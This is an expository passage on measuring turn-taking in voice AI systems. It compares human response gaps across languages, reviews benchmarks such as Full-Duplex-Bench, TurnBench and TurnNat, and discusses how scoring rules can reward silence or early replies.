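The evaluator first needs the caller and the system recorded on separate channels. In a single mixed track, a program cannot easily identify who is talking during an overlap or detect whether the speaker has changed after a silence. For the human conversations in their benchmark, *TURNBENCH*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) put the two speakers in separate sound-isolated booths. In an ordinary call, however, the system's voice can leak from the caller's loudspeaker into the caller's microphone, and a program may then count it as the caller talking.

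The next step is voice activity detection, which marks when each person is speaking. Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, describe a procedure that evaluators can copy:

1. Label every 10 milliseconds (ms) of each channel as speech or silence. Fill in silences shorter than 180 ms, because sounds such as "p" and "t" contain a brief silence, and delete bursts of sound shorter than 90 ms, which are probably knocks.
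2. Combine the channels, so that at every instant one person, the other, both or neither is talking.
3. Check who was talking before and after each silence or overlap. This separates pauses from response gaps, and an overlap during which the speaker changes counts as a negative gap.

The measured length of a gap depends on how sensitive the speech detector is. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, cite a 1968 analysis of sixteen phone calls between American friends. The average gap ranged from 345 to 456 ms, depending only on how loud a sound had to be to count as speech. A less sensitive detector misses the quiet edges of words, so silences look longer.

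The evaluator must also decide what counts as the start of a reply. Stivers and colleagues (2009) counted an audible breath or even a nod in their study of ten languages, *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*. Fukuda, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *M3-DuplexBench*, transcribe a system's speech and use the start of its first word. Neither rule separates "Let me look" from an actual answer. If a system says "Let me look" after 0.3 seconds and gives the pickup date after 4 seconds, the evaluator should record both delays.

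Finding the end of a turn is harder because it requires a definition of a turn. Fukuda and colleagues split speech wherever a silence exceeds half a second and treat any piece of 0.8 seconds or less as a backchannel. By that rule, a plain "Yes" is a backchannel even when it answers a question. *Overrated gaps* (2022) found that many stretches of speech in three collections of transcribed conversation contained only one or two words. Speakers often continued something they had been saying earlier instead of responding to the stretch just before theirs, so the silence after a "mhmm" may not be a response gap.

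Leaving out the intervals next to very short utterances also changes the figures. Heldner, Edlund and colleagues (2011), in *Very short utterances and timing in turn-taking*, found that this moved the typical gap closer to zero and widened the spread. Lunsford, Heeman and Rennie (2016), in *Measuring Turn-Taking Offsets in Human-Human Dialogues*, warn that interruptions, late backchannels and simultaneous starts can make conversation look more disorderly than it is.

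The choice of which speaker changes to count can affect whether people seem to reply early or late. In the recordings by Jiang and colleagues, the median change of speaker comes 281 ms before the previous turn ends. If interruptions are excluded, it comes 151 ms before the end. Among changes with no overlap, it comes 380 ms after.

The measured delay also depends on how a test handles very late and missing replies. Jiang and colleagues look for a system's reply up to 3 seconds after a turn ends and report the median delay, while Fukuda and colleagues wait up to 10 seconds and report the mean. Moshi's delay is 0.70 seconds in the first test and 1.60 seconds in the second. The conversations also differed, since the first test used sessions of about 12 minutes, during which Moshi gradually fell silent, and the second used English clips of about 2 minutes. Both tests leave unanswered turns out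 of the delay figure, and Moshi responded to only 23% of turn endings in the first, so the response rate should be reported with the delay.

Finally, the length of the gap depends on where it is measured. Suppose the shop's server logs a gap of 300 ms. If the caller's voice takes 80 ms to arrive, the reply takes 80 ms to travel back, and the phone stores sound for 60 ms before playing it, the caller hears a gap of 520 ms. Recording both channels at the caller's end captures all three delays.

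Published response times measure different things. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Live, Jiang and colleagues report a median of 1.23 seconds, which includes network delay and the time needed to produce speech. They also report 0.37 seconds for VAP, a program that predicts who will speak next, but that is only the time VAP takes to signal that a turn has ended. A system using VAP would still have to wait for another model to produce the reply.

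### How long people take

Heldner and Edlund measured changes of speaker in three collections of recorded conversations. In the Dutch one, people mostly chatted, by telephone or face to face. In the other two, one person described a route on a map so that the other could draw it.

| | Dutch | Scottish English | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of speaker | 43,374 | 15,487 | 2,060 |
| Mean gap | 8 ms | 223 ms | 295 ms |
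| Median gap | 111 ms | 110 ms | 130 ms |
| Standard deviation | 661 ms | 985 ms | 1,182 ms |
| Share with overlap | 40% | 42% | 40% |

The medians are almost identical, but the means differ by nearly 300 ms. One likely reason is that the Dutch data exclude gaps and overlaps longer than 2 seconds, while a few very long silences can raise the other two means. The most common gap was about 200 ms in all three collections. The spread was far larger than the typical gap, and Heldner and Edlund conclude that people cannot be aiming for any constant value, whether 0 or 200 ms.

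Comparisons of reply times should treat overlaps the same way for people and machines. The Dutch mean of 8 ms includes overlaps as negative gaps, while the mean of the silent gaps alone is 424 ms. A system that never overlaps will therefore look about 400 ms slower if the shop compares it with the 8 ms mean instead of the 424 ms mean.

Stivers and colleagues measured answers to yes–no questions in informal conversations on video. Levinson and Torreira list the averages:

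| Language | Mean gap before the answer |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 7 ms |
| Tzeltal (Mexico) | 67 ms |
| Yélî Dnye (Papua New Guinea) | 71 ms |
| Dutch | 108 ms |
| Korean | 182 ms |
| English | 236 ms |
| Italian | 309 ms |
| Lao | 419 ms |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom (Namibia) | 423 ms |
| Danish | 468 ms |

*Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports a mean of 208 ms across all the answers, and every language's mean was within roughly a quarter of a second of that. Means can mislead here as well. For English, some slow answers raised the mean to 236 ms, but the median was 0 ms, according to Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets*, so half of the answers began no later than the end of the question.

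Other studies have found faster and slower averages. *Human turn-taking development* cites work by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld on 24 languages that found an average of only 59 ms. Gardner found an average of 750 ms between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, based on only 62 questions. *Expanded transition spaces*, which reports the Garrwa average, advises caution about explaining it by culture.

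In every language that Stivers and colleagues studied, people confirmed faster than they disconfirmed. People also answered sooner when the questioner was looking at them. Levinson and Torreira describe unpublished data from the same study in which questions with words such as "what" or "why" got slower answers than yes–no questions. They suggest that the slower answers take more thought. A caller who asks "Is it ready?" should therefore expect a quicker reply than one who asks "What was wrong with it?"

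Gap length also varies with the setting and the speakers. Heldner and Edlund cite studies in which people left shorter gaps when arguing than when chatting, and longer ones when a task was difficult. Most of the studies they cite also found longer gaps when speakers could see each other, though one found the opposite. In a large collection of American phone calls, Language Log found a median gap of 130 ms between two men and 30 ms between two women.

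People also adjust their gaps to their partner's, so a slow system may make its callers slower. Because so many things affect timing, the bicycle shop should again use its own staff as the human reference.

### Why people plan a reply in advance

Speakers need at least 600 ms to prepare even one new word, yet gaps between turns average around 200 ms. Levinson and Torreira argue from these figures that people must begin preparing a reply while the other person is still talking, which requires predicting what that person will say.

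People usually reply sooner than they could if they waited for silence. A silence becomes recognizable as the end of a turn only after about 200 ms, because silences inside words can last almost that long. Choosing between two prepared replies takes another 350 ms, for a total of 550 ms. But 70 to 82% of the speaker changes that Heldner and Edlund measured came within 500 ms.

Experiments support the idea of early preparation. In one that Levinson and Torreira describe, people listened to turns from real conversations and pressed a button when they expected each turn to end. When the wording was predictable, their brain activity showed signs of preparation about 1.2 seconds before the end, roughly halfway through the turn.

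Heldner and Edlund had instead argued that people might often react to the end of a turn, or to a change of pitch just before it. Between 41 and 45% of the gaps and overlaps they measured were gaps longer than 200 ms, about the time a person needs to make a simple prepared sound in response to a signal. Their view is partly compatible with Levinson and Torreira's, since a person can prepare the words early and still wait for a signal before saying them. Levinson and Torreira have the stronger case on whether people react to silence alone, because a real answer takes longer to start than a simple prepared sound.

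A system that waits for half a second of silence will start most of its replies later than people do, and it will often be wrong about whose turn it is. In the Scottish recordings, 56% of pauses lasted more than 500 ms, compared with 47.5% of gaps, and there were more pauses than gaps. So a silence that long was more likely to come in the middle of someone's speech than at a change of speaker.

No system has yet matched people's ability to anticipate the end of a turn without also making false starts. Of the 14 systems Jiang and colleagues tested, only a crude loudness detector typically signalled the end of a turn early, by 117 ms. It did so by also responding to 63% of the pauses inside turns.

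### How slow and fast replies come across

In conversation between people, a long gap before a reply can suggest that the answer is unwelcome. Levinson and Torreira quote a telephone call in which someone asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and then answers himself: "Probably not." In recorded conversations, gaps of 700 ms or more tend to precede refusals and other unwelcome responses. In experiments, listeners began to expect such a response when the gap reached 600 ms.

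If a caller asks the bicycle shop's system "Can I have it by Friday?" and slow computers make it take 1.2 seconds to say yes, the caller may briefly expect a no. But the experiments were about people, and callers who know they are talking to a machine might attribute the delay to computing, especially if every reply takes equally long.

Technical delays also disrupt conversation between people. *Video Consultations Between Patients and Clinicians in Diabetes, Cancer, and Heart Failure* found that patients and clinicians tolerated or ignored delays of up to about 200 ms. Delays of about 500 ms or more led to silences and to people talking over each other. Most of the 151 overlaps ended quickly, when one person stopped after a syllable or two. Four consultations accounted for 84 of the overlaps.

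Replies can also come too quickly. Heldner and Edlund say that an instant answer to a complicated question may sound insincere, though they base this on anecdote and introspection. They also report that very short gaps before a computer's replies sometimes disturbed people in informal tests in their laboratory. These observations are suggestive, but they don't give evaluators a threshold for "too fast".

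People in the Speech Agent Arena preferred quicker systems, but even the favourite took 0.96 seconds to reply, which is slower than the average for any language in the table above. When all the systems are that slow, a faster reply is usually also more human, so the preference does not show that people would want an instant reply to every question.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose the bicycle shop's staff and two systems answer the same eight remarks from a caller. The steady system always replies after 300 ms. The varied system uses the same eight gaps as the staff, but in a slightly different order. A third column shows the varied system using those gaps in the reverse of the staff's order. The figures are invented and in milliseconds.

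| Caller's remark | Staff | Steady | Varied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's the red one with the basket. | −200 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hello? | 0 | 300 | −200 | 600 |
| Is that the bike shop? | 100 | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| Are you open on Saturday? | 200 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Can I pay by card? | 300 | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| What time do you close? | 400 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Why did the chain cost so much? | 600 | 300 | 1,000 | 0 |
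| Could you finish it tonight? | 1,000 | 300 | 600 | −200 |
| **Mean gap** | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| **Error against the matched staff reply** | 0 | 275 | 200 | 550 |
| **Distance from the staff's distribution** | 0 | 275 | 0 | 0 |

The mean does not distinguish between them. The matched error is the average difference between how long the system and the staff took to reply to the same remark, regardless of which was faster. For "Hello?", the steady system's error is 300 ms and the varied system's is 200 ms.

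The last row compares the sorted gaps, regardless of which reply belongs to which remark, as in the earlier example of the shop's three systems. This measure, called the Wasserstein distance, is how far the gaps would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other.

Each measure misses some problems. The reversed system has a perfect distribution of reply times, but it takes a full second to acknowledge the red bike and starts answering "Could you finish it tonight?" before the caller has finished asking. Both mistakes show up in the matched error.

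But the matched error can also favour an unnatural system. If the varied system used its gaps in random order, its error would average about 388 ms, higher than the steady system's 275 ms. A system that cannot predict which replies should be slow gets its lowest matched error by always using a middling gap, which the distribution distance penalizes.

A system that always replied after exactly 0 ms would rank 300 ms ahead of the steady one on speed but would match the staff less closely. Its matched error and its distance from the staff would both be 350 ms, compared with 275 ms for the steady system.

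### What happens with real systems

Many benchmarks treat a shorter delay as better. Fukuda and colleagues report delay this way too, but they also compute its error relative to the human's delay at the same point. For English conversation, they take recordings of two people talking and let a model stand in for one of them. The model hears the other person's side, and they compare the gap it leaves at each change of turn with the gap the real person left there.

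| Model | Share of turns taken | Mean delay | Mean error against the human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi-RL | 96% | 0.58 s | 1.47 s |
| PersonaPlex-RL | 93% | 0.97 s | 1.64 s |
| PersonaPlex | 89% | 1.41 s | 1.69 s |
| Moshi | 73% | 1.60 s | 2.13 s |
| BayLing-Duplex | 89% | 1.67 s | 1.42 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 80% | 2.66 s | 2.21 s |
| DuplexCascade | 70% | 4.92 s | 4.00 s |

"RL" marks versions with further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour.

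The mean delays of Moshi and BayLing-Duplex differ by only 0.07 seconds, but Moshi's error is 0.71 seconds larger, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two errors do not overlap. Moshi-RL replies more than a second sooner than BayLing-Duplex, but its timing is no closer to a human's. BayLing-Duplex has the lowest error, but its lead over Moshi-RL is too small to count as a real difference.

DuplexCascade, the slowest system in the table, also has the least human timing. Among the faster models, quicker replies don't necessarily have more human timing, and more systems are becoming that fast. PersonaPlex's mean delay was 0.35 seconds when the task was answering questions instead of chatting.

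The errors probably overstate how badly the models do, because the other speaker is a recording that cannot react to what the model has said, so the conversation may stop making sense. Fukuda and colleagues also fed six models the real speaker's earlier words as if the models had said them. Four then tended to reply sooner, which suggests that the mismatch with the recording had been slowing them down.

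The error also needs a human baseline. Two people would not leave identical gaps at the same point in a conversation, so even a perfectly human system would not score zero. The published results include no error for a second person, so it is hard to say how much of the 1.42 seconds comes from the model and how much is ordinary human variation. The shop could measure that variation by having two staff members answer the same recorded questions, then use the difference between their gaps as the standard for its systems.

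## Testing pauses, interruptions and listener signals

Response gaps show how quickly a system replies, but not whether it should have spoken. A caller trying to remember a name wants silence, while one telling a long story may want an occasional "mhmm". A caller who interrupts with "Thursday? You told me today!" wants the system to stop talking. Researchers test how a system handles these moments by playing it short recordings, each built around one of them, and scoring what it does next.

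Many recent papers use Full-Duplex-Bench, a series of tests by Guan-Ting Lin of National Taiwan University and colleagues. (FD-Bench is a separate series with a confusingly similar name, as *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns.)

### Four situations and one rule

For version 1.0, Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, assembled 727 clips of one person talking:

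| Situation | Clips | Source | Should the system take the turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person pauses mid-turn | 353 | 216 recorded, 137 synthetic | No |
| The person talks at length, leaving room for backchannels | 55 | Recorded | No |
| The person finishes a turn | 119 | Recorded | Yes |
| The person interrupts | 200 | Synthetic | Yes |

The recorded pauses last between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds. The clips of finished turns come from moments when the real listener replied within 0.4 seconds, so the turn had clearly ended. Lin and colleagues added five seconds of silence to these clips to give the system time to answer.

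A program transcribes whatever the system says and scores each clip. Silence scores 0, and so does a backchannel, defined as a single word lasting less than a second. Any other speech counts as a takeover and scores 1. The takeover rate is the average score over all the clips for a situation.

Suppose that in one clip the bicycle shop's caller says, "It's under… Okafor, or it might be my sister's name," with a 0.8-second pause after "under". (The 1.2-second pause in the original call would be too long for the recorded set.) Four possible reactions would score as follows:

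| What the system says | Length | Words | Takeover score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| "Mhmm" | 0.3 s | 1 | 0 |
| "Take your time" | 0.8 s | 3 | 1 |
| "What name is it under?" | 1.2 s | 5 | 1 |

Under this rule, saying "Take your time" counts the same as cutting the caller off, even though a patient shop assistant might well say it. If a system took over in 30 of 100 such clips, its takeover rate would be 30%. Some papers, such as *D2* (2026), instead report pause handling as 100 minus the takeover rate, so a higher number is better.

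When the person finishes a turn or interrupts, the program also measures latency, the time until the system starts to reply. It leaves out clips in which the system never took the turn. For interruptions, a language model rates how well the reply fits what the person said, on a scale from 0 to 5.

*Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that the official latency calculation counts any reply that starts before the end of the turn as zero, so a system that cuts in two seconds early appears to respond instantly. When *DiffuPlex* reran the test, Moshi had an average latency of 0.000 seconds, which suggests that it started early in practically every clip.

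### Comparing backchannels with people's

Lin and colleagues used recordings from an earlier study to find out when a listener might say "mhmm". In that study, people heard one side of a conversation and gave short responses, or backchannels, wherever they liked. About 59 people responded to each clip. Counting the responses in each 200-millisecond window of a clip gives a distribution, *Q*, of when people responded. The system's backchannels give a second distribution, *P*.

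The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). With *M* as the average of *P* and *Q*:

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

In an invented clip with four windows, half of people's responses fall in the second window and half in the third. A system that says "mhmm" once has a divergence of 0.31 if it does so in the second window and 1.00 if it does so in the first. For a system that says nothing, Lin and colleagues assume an even spread over all the windows, which here also gives 0.31. A silent system therefore scores as well as one that says "mhmm" at a good moment, and far better than one that says it at a bad moment.

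Real clips have many more windows, so staying silent scores worse, but a single listener also cannot match a distribution built from dozens of people. Like a mean opinion score, this score needs a human reference.

### How silence wins

A system that never speaks has a perfect takeover rate of zero in the 353 pause clips and the 55 backchannel clips. It fails every time someone finishes a turn or interrupts, but it still does the right thing in 408 of the 727 clips, or 56%. A system that always takes the turn does the right thing in only 44%.

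Slow systems get some of the same benefit. Soltani and Boulianne (2026), in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, built a simple cascaded system that took over in only 1% of the English pause clips. But it answered only 53% of finished turns, and took about seven seconds to do so. It probably stayed silent during the pauses mostly because it couldn't produce a reply in time.

Soltani and Boulianne also made French versions of the four tests and, unusually, scored the real people in the recordings. One French set comes from telephone calls, mostly between friends and relatives. The other comes from hotel enquiries in which a hidden human operator played the part of a machine. The table sets these people beside two systems on the English clips:

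| | People, phone calls | People, hotel enquiries | PersonaPlex, English | Slow cascade, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover during pauses | 19% | 4% | 30% | 1% |
| Takeover while the other person talks at length | 27% | n/a | 26% | 9% |
| Backchannel divergence | 0.59 | n/a | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Takeover after a finished turn | 77% | 99% | 94% | 53% |
| Latency after a finished turn | 0.17 s | 0.33 s | 0.32 s | 7.16 s |
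| Takeover after an interruption | 86% | 92% | 96% | 38% |
| Latency after an interruption | 1.59 s | 2.15 s | 0.15 s | 2.61 s |

The columns come from different conversations in different languages, so small differences mean little. But friends on the telephone spoke during about a fifth of each other's pauses, and the slow cascade handles pauses better than they do by the official standard. PersonaPlex replies to an interruption about ten times as fast as the people did, which also scores as better on the benchmark. Even the people's backchannels have a divergence of 0.59.

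The real operators' replies to interruptions also scored lower for content than a French cascade's (2.8 versus 3.5 out of 5), though with only 38 clips the difference could be due to chance. Soltani and Boulianne conclude that improving these scores does not always make a system more natural.

One fix is to always report the pause score with the score for finished turns. In TurnBench, a benchmark of hand-labelled conversations, Jiang and colleagues rank systems by the share of turn endings they detect, but place any system that reacts to more than 15% of mid-turn pauses below all those that don't. A silent system stays within the pause limit but detects no turn endings, so it ranks last among the systems within that limit.

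### When both sides are talking

In the original clips, the system mostly has to decide whether to start. Version 1.5 tests what it does when someone else speaks while it is already talking. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, made 499 synthetic overlaps of four kinds:

- The user interrupts with a new request, and the system should stop and respond to it.
- The user says something like "mm-hmm", and the system should carry on.
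- The user speaks to somebody else in the room, and the system should carry on, or at most check who was being addressed.
- A stranger talks in the background, and the system should again carry on.

GPT-4o reads a transcript of what the system said afterwards and classifies it as responding, resuming, expressing confusion or none of these. A program also measures stop latency, the time from the start of the overlapping speech until the system falls silent. In the bicycle call, the caller said "Thursday?" at 12.7 seconds and the system stopped at 13.1, a stop latency of 0.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues treat a low stop latency as good for interruptions and a high one as good in the other three cases.

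The systems they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, but the results show a trade-off that newer designs still have to deal with:

| System | Responds to an interruption | Resumes after a backchannel | Resumes after talk to someone else | Resumes after background speech | Stop latency after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% | 0.23 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 80% | 25% | 25% | 1.42 s |
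| Moshi | 50% | 6% | 19% | 7% | 1.16 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% | 2.20 s |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 2.25 s |

GPT-4o Realtime was best at yielding to interruptions, but it also answered people who were not talking to it. Amazon's Nova Sonic ignored nearly all the distractions and most of the genuine interruptions.

Part of the problem is that an interruption and a backchannel can sound alike at first. GPT-4o Realtime fell silent after about 0.2 seconds in all four cases, which is too soon to know whether "yeah" will turn into "yeah, but I need it today". Jiang and colleagues found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy in programs that only detect interruptions. OpenAI's silence-based detector typically needed 0.18 seconds, but it reacted to nearly half of all backchannels and noises. The VAP predictor took about a second and reacted to 11% of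 them.

People don't stop instantly either. In the conversations that Jiang and colleagues recorded, speakers who lost the turn to an interruption kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds. On that evidence, Freeze-Omni's stop latency of 1.42 seconds was the most human in the table, though the lowest latency counts as the best.

### Replacing the recording with an examiner

People in a recording cannot react to what a system says, and a single clip cannot show whether the system remembers a correction made two minutes earlier.

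*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests a voice system by having another voice model, GPT-Realtime, play the user. This examiner has a role and a list of goals, such as asking for a table, giving the party size, leaving a name and confirming the booking. It moves to the next goal only when the system has met the current one, and otherwise rephrases its request. A "fast" examiner may interrupt or give backchannels, while a "slow" one waits until the system has finished or paused for too long. The tasks cover everyday requests, corrections ("Oh, please make it hot"), references that shift ("the one near the park") and unsafe requests.

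A Gemini model then scores turn-taking and instruction-following from 1 to 5 at each exchange, and also scores whole conversations for corrections, references or safety. GPT-Realtime, Moshi and Freeze-Omni all got worse as conversations went on. Moshi's score for keeping track of references rose from 2.76 with the fast examiner to 3.84 with the slow one, so what looks like poor memory may partly be difficulty keeping up.

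The examiner makes the test more like live talk, but *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that it also makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what the examiner itself can do. For instance, an examiner that is poor at backchannels can't test how a system handles good ones. The highest-scoring system, GPT-Realtime, was also the examiner. Two copies of one model may easily follow each other's timing, so the comparison would be worth repeating with a different examiner.

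Lin and colleagues checked the judge against human scores for 120 conversations. The correlation for turn-taking was 0.61, which may be enough to detect a large difference between systems but not a small one. The judge also works from timed transcripts, so it can't distinguish a sympathetic "mhmm" from a bored one.

### Scores of newer systems

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) collect published scores for version 1.0 in *An LLM Is All You Need* and add results for their own system, which they built at the company AveraLabs by adapting an ordinary multimodal model. The two pause figures are for synthetic and recorded speech.

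| System | Takeover in pauses | Backchannel divergence | Takeover after a finished turn | Latency | Takeover after an interruption | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 1% / 12% | 0.98 | 100% | 1.47 s | 97% | 1.50 s |
| Gemini Live 2.0 | 26% / 31% | 0.90 | 66% | 1.30 s | 89% | 1.18 s |
| AveraLabs | 17% / 27% | 0.75 | 100% | 0.44 s | 100% | 0.60 s |
| PersonaPlex | 58% / 66% | 0.65 | 99% | 0.07 s | 100% | 0.40 s |
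| Freeze-Omni | 64% / 48% | 1.00 | 34% | 0.95 s | 87% | 1.41 s |
| Moshi | 99% / 98% | 0.96 | 94% | 0.27 s | 100% | 0.26 s |

No system does best on every measure. GPT-Realtime almost never speaks during a pause, but it takes about a second and a half to answer and gives hardly any backchannels. PersonaPlex has the most human-like backchannel timing and replies almost at once, but it speaks during most pauses. Moshi takes the turn in nearly every clip, whatever the situation, so its high scores for finished turns and interruptions don't show that it can detect when to speak.

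Different papers sometimes report different scores for the same system. PersonaPlex takes over in 58% of the synthetic pauses in this table but only 31% in the *DiffuPlex* rerun. Soltani and Boulianne got 30% for all the English pauses together. The difference between runs is larger than the difference between many systems, and nobody has explained it. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs*, a dataset on Hugging Face, contains the recorded responses from 11 complete runs, which could help researchers trace such differences.

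*DiffuPlex* also had people rate some of the interruption clips. They gave Moshi 2.86 out of 5 and PersonaPlex 4.10, so the ratings match the benchmark results at least for Moshi, which fails to stop talking. The raters scored PersonaPlex and a version with further training almost the same, although on the benchmark the further-trained version replied faster to finished turns and produced backchannels more often.

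### OpenAI's 30 points

OpenAI's September announcement reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier OpenAI voice model. The figure combines different skills. OpenAI describes one test as covering pause handling, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels, which are the four situations in version 1.0 of the benchmark. It describes another as covering background speech, speech to another person, backchannels and interruptions, which are the four types of overlap in version 1.5. OpenAI also lists reply speed and tests of whether the system uses software tools correctly when a spoken request contains hesitations and corrections.

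A gain in a composite score does not show which part improved, but the published scores narrow it down. In the table above, the original GPT-Realtime made the right choice in about 92% of pauses, all the backchannel clips, all the finished turns and 97% of interruptions. These average 97%, so they could improve by only 3 points. Unless GPT-Realtime-2.1 was far worse than its predecessor, most of the 30-point gain must come from something other than the basic takeover rates.

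The result more likely comes from reply speed, backchannel timing and overlapping speech, where models that wait for the caller to finish are weak. OpenAI mentions large gains in turn-taking latency and interactive behaviour. If so, the result is good evidence that GPT-Live-1 is quicker and handles overlaps better, but weaker evidence that it is more human-like, because the speed scores keep improving even after a system is faster than people. The bicycle shop should ask for the separate scores.

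### One word, several definitions

Jiang and colleagues object that every benchmark defines backchannels, fillers and interruptions differently, so an apparent gain may come from the definition. For example, a caller's friend might say "Oh no, really?" and then let the caller continue. Version 1.0 counts this as taking the turn because the phrase has three words. It is a backchannel in TurnBench, which defines backchannels by whether the listener claims the turn, not by length.

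The definition of a takeover can affect how systems rank on pause handling. *FLEXI* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also measured takeovers during pauses, but its ranking was nearly the opposite of version 1.0's. Moshi, the worst system in version 1.0, was the best of four in *FLEXI*, with a takeover rate of 55%, compared with 84% for a Gemini model and 94% for Freeze-Omni. The two tests used different recordings and Gemini versions, and they also counted takeovers differently. *FLEXI* checks for a takeover until the end of the pause plus the system's own average latency, so that late replies from slow systems are counted too. Moshi also spoke before the user had finished in 79% of *FLEXI*'s ordinary turn-taking clips, so some of its mistakes may have come too early to count as reactions to a pause.

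Ge and colleagues also test clips in which the user describes an emergency and the model should interrupt. Freeze-Omni interrupted in 54% of these clips and Gemini in none, yet Gemini's replies showed more awareness of the danger. Freeze-Omni seems to have been interrupting regardless of what the user said, but a takeover rate alone would have counted those interruptions as successes.

Jiang and colleagues propose using one set of labels, taken from research on human conversation, for every test. Three annotators labelled each of 154 conversations between voice actors, about 30 hours in all, using 17 categories that the researchers then merged into seven. Agreement between annotators was high (0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The scoring program ignores events on which no two annotators agreed. This removes about 14% of the labels, mostly for overlapping speech where it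 was unclear whether the new speaker had taken the turn. These cases most require good judgment from a system, so excluding them may inflate the scores somewhat.

TurnBench's conversations cover six styles, from casual chat to argument. Every interruption-detection program that Jiang and colleagues tested raised more false alarms in casual talk than in arguments, because friends give each other more backchannels. A benchmark made only of arguments would therefore make the same programs look better. TurnBench contains only English studio recordings, and it doesn't yet score how full-duplex models handle interruptions.

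### From English to French

Soltani and Boulianne also tested whether the scores carry over to another language. The clearest failure was in reply content. PersonaPlex, which speaks English, scored 4.7 out of 5 for its replies to English interruptions and 0.1 for its replies to French ones. This gap is unsurprising, but it would badly distort a composite score that included the rating.

Timing changed less, and the change varied by system. On the French phone calls, PersonaPlex answered 79% of finished turns, down from 94%, and its latency rose from 0.3 to 0.9 seconds. Freeze-Omni's scores for pauses and finished turns hardly changed. Perhaps PersonaPlex relies more than Freeze-Omni on understanding the words to recognize the end of a turn.

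The French and English tests differ in more than language. The French pauses last more than 0.7 seconds, while the recorded English ones can be as short as 0.4 seconds, and the French calls are very informal. The only French-speaking system in the study was also a slow cascade. The results support testing each system in the language its callers speak, with local people as the reference, but they can't show how much of a change in score is due to French.

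### Judges that learn from examples

All these tests depend on hand-written rules. Researchers can instead train a program on examples of conversation to judge a system's timing. *Talking Turns* did this with Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. According to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*, the program learns when people speak, pause or give a backchannel, then scores whether a system's behaviour at each moment matches theirs.

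Lin and colleagues object that a judge trained on one collection of conversations may not suit other kinds. It may also be unreliable on interruptions. When Jiang and colleagues tested a predictor from the same work on their own recordings, it found 83% of turn endings but only 57% of interruptions. However, the predictor could use only the conversation up to each point, while a judge of finished recordings could in principle also use what came afterwards.

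*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate judge. The model takes audio from both sides of a dialogue, writes separate analyses of the content and the timing, and gives a pass only if both are acceptable, so a prompt but nonsensical reply should fail. It correctly judged 98.5% of synthetic dialogues like those it had trained on, but only 77% of real conversations between people and machines, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Most of the training dialogues were synthetic, with faults inserted on purpose, and real faults are presumably less clear-cut. A pass-or-fail verdict also can't rank two systems that both pass.

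### Scoring timing by how predictable it is

In another approach, a program learns from human conversations to predict who will speak next, and an evaluator measures how far a new conversation departs from those predictions. This requires no rules about good behaviour or examples of faults. The departure is small when a reply comes at the usual time, and large when it comes two seconds late or in the middle of somebody's sentence.

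Voice activity projection (VAP), a method that Ekstedt and Skantze introduced in 2022, makes this kind of prediction. It uses the audio of both speakers up to a given moment to predict when each will be talking during the next two seconds. Nobody has to label the training recordings by hand, because they already show when each person spoke next.

Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *TurnNat*, turned such predictions into a single naturalness score. They trained their predictors on about 250 hours of conversation between people. The scoring then works as follows:

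1. A speech detector finds where each speaker starts and stops. Each start or stop is a boundary, and the program scores the two seconds leading up to it.
2. At every moment in those two seconds, the program divides the next two seconds into four time bins: 0 to 200 milliseconds, 200 to 600, 600 to 1,200 and 1,200 to 2,000. The early bins are shorter because small differences matter more there.
3. A speaker counts as active in a bin if they are talking for more than half of it. Two speakers and four bins give eight yes-or-no answers, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible states.
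4. The predictor gives each of the 256 states a probability. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the state that really followed.
5. The program averages the surprise over each boundary. It then takes the mean over all the boundaries and the mean over the worst quarter of them, averages the two, and puts a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better.

Suppose the caller finishes asking "Is it ready?" and the system starts a long reply 0.3 seconds later. The caller is silent in all four bins, and the system is silent in the first and active in the other three. If the predictor gives that state a probability of 0.20, the surprise is −ln 0.20 = 1.6. If the system waits 1.5 seconds instead, it is active only in the last bin. If the predictor gives that state a probability of 0.01, the surprise is 4.6. A predictor that gave all 256 states equal probability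 would have a surprise of 5.5 every time.

The next table shows scores for two invented conversations, a calm repair call and an argument about a bill. Each has eight boundaries, so the worst quarter is two. Each conversation appears in its original form and again with one late reply, which for simplicity affects only one boundary.

| Conversation | Surprise at each boundary | Mean | Mean of worst two | Score |
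|---|---|---|---|---|
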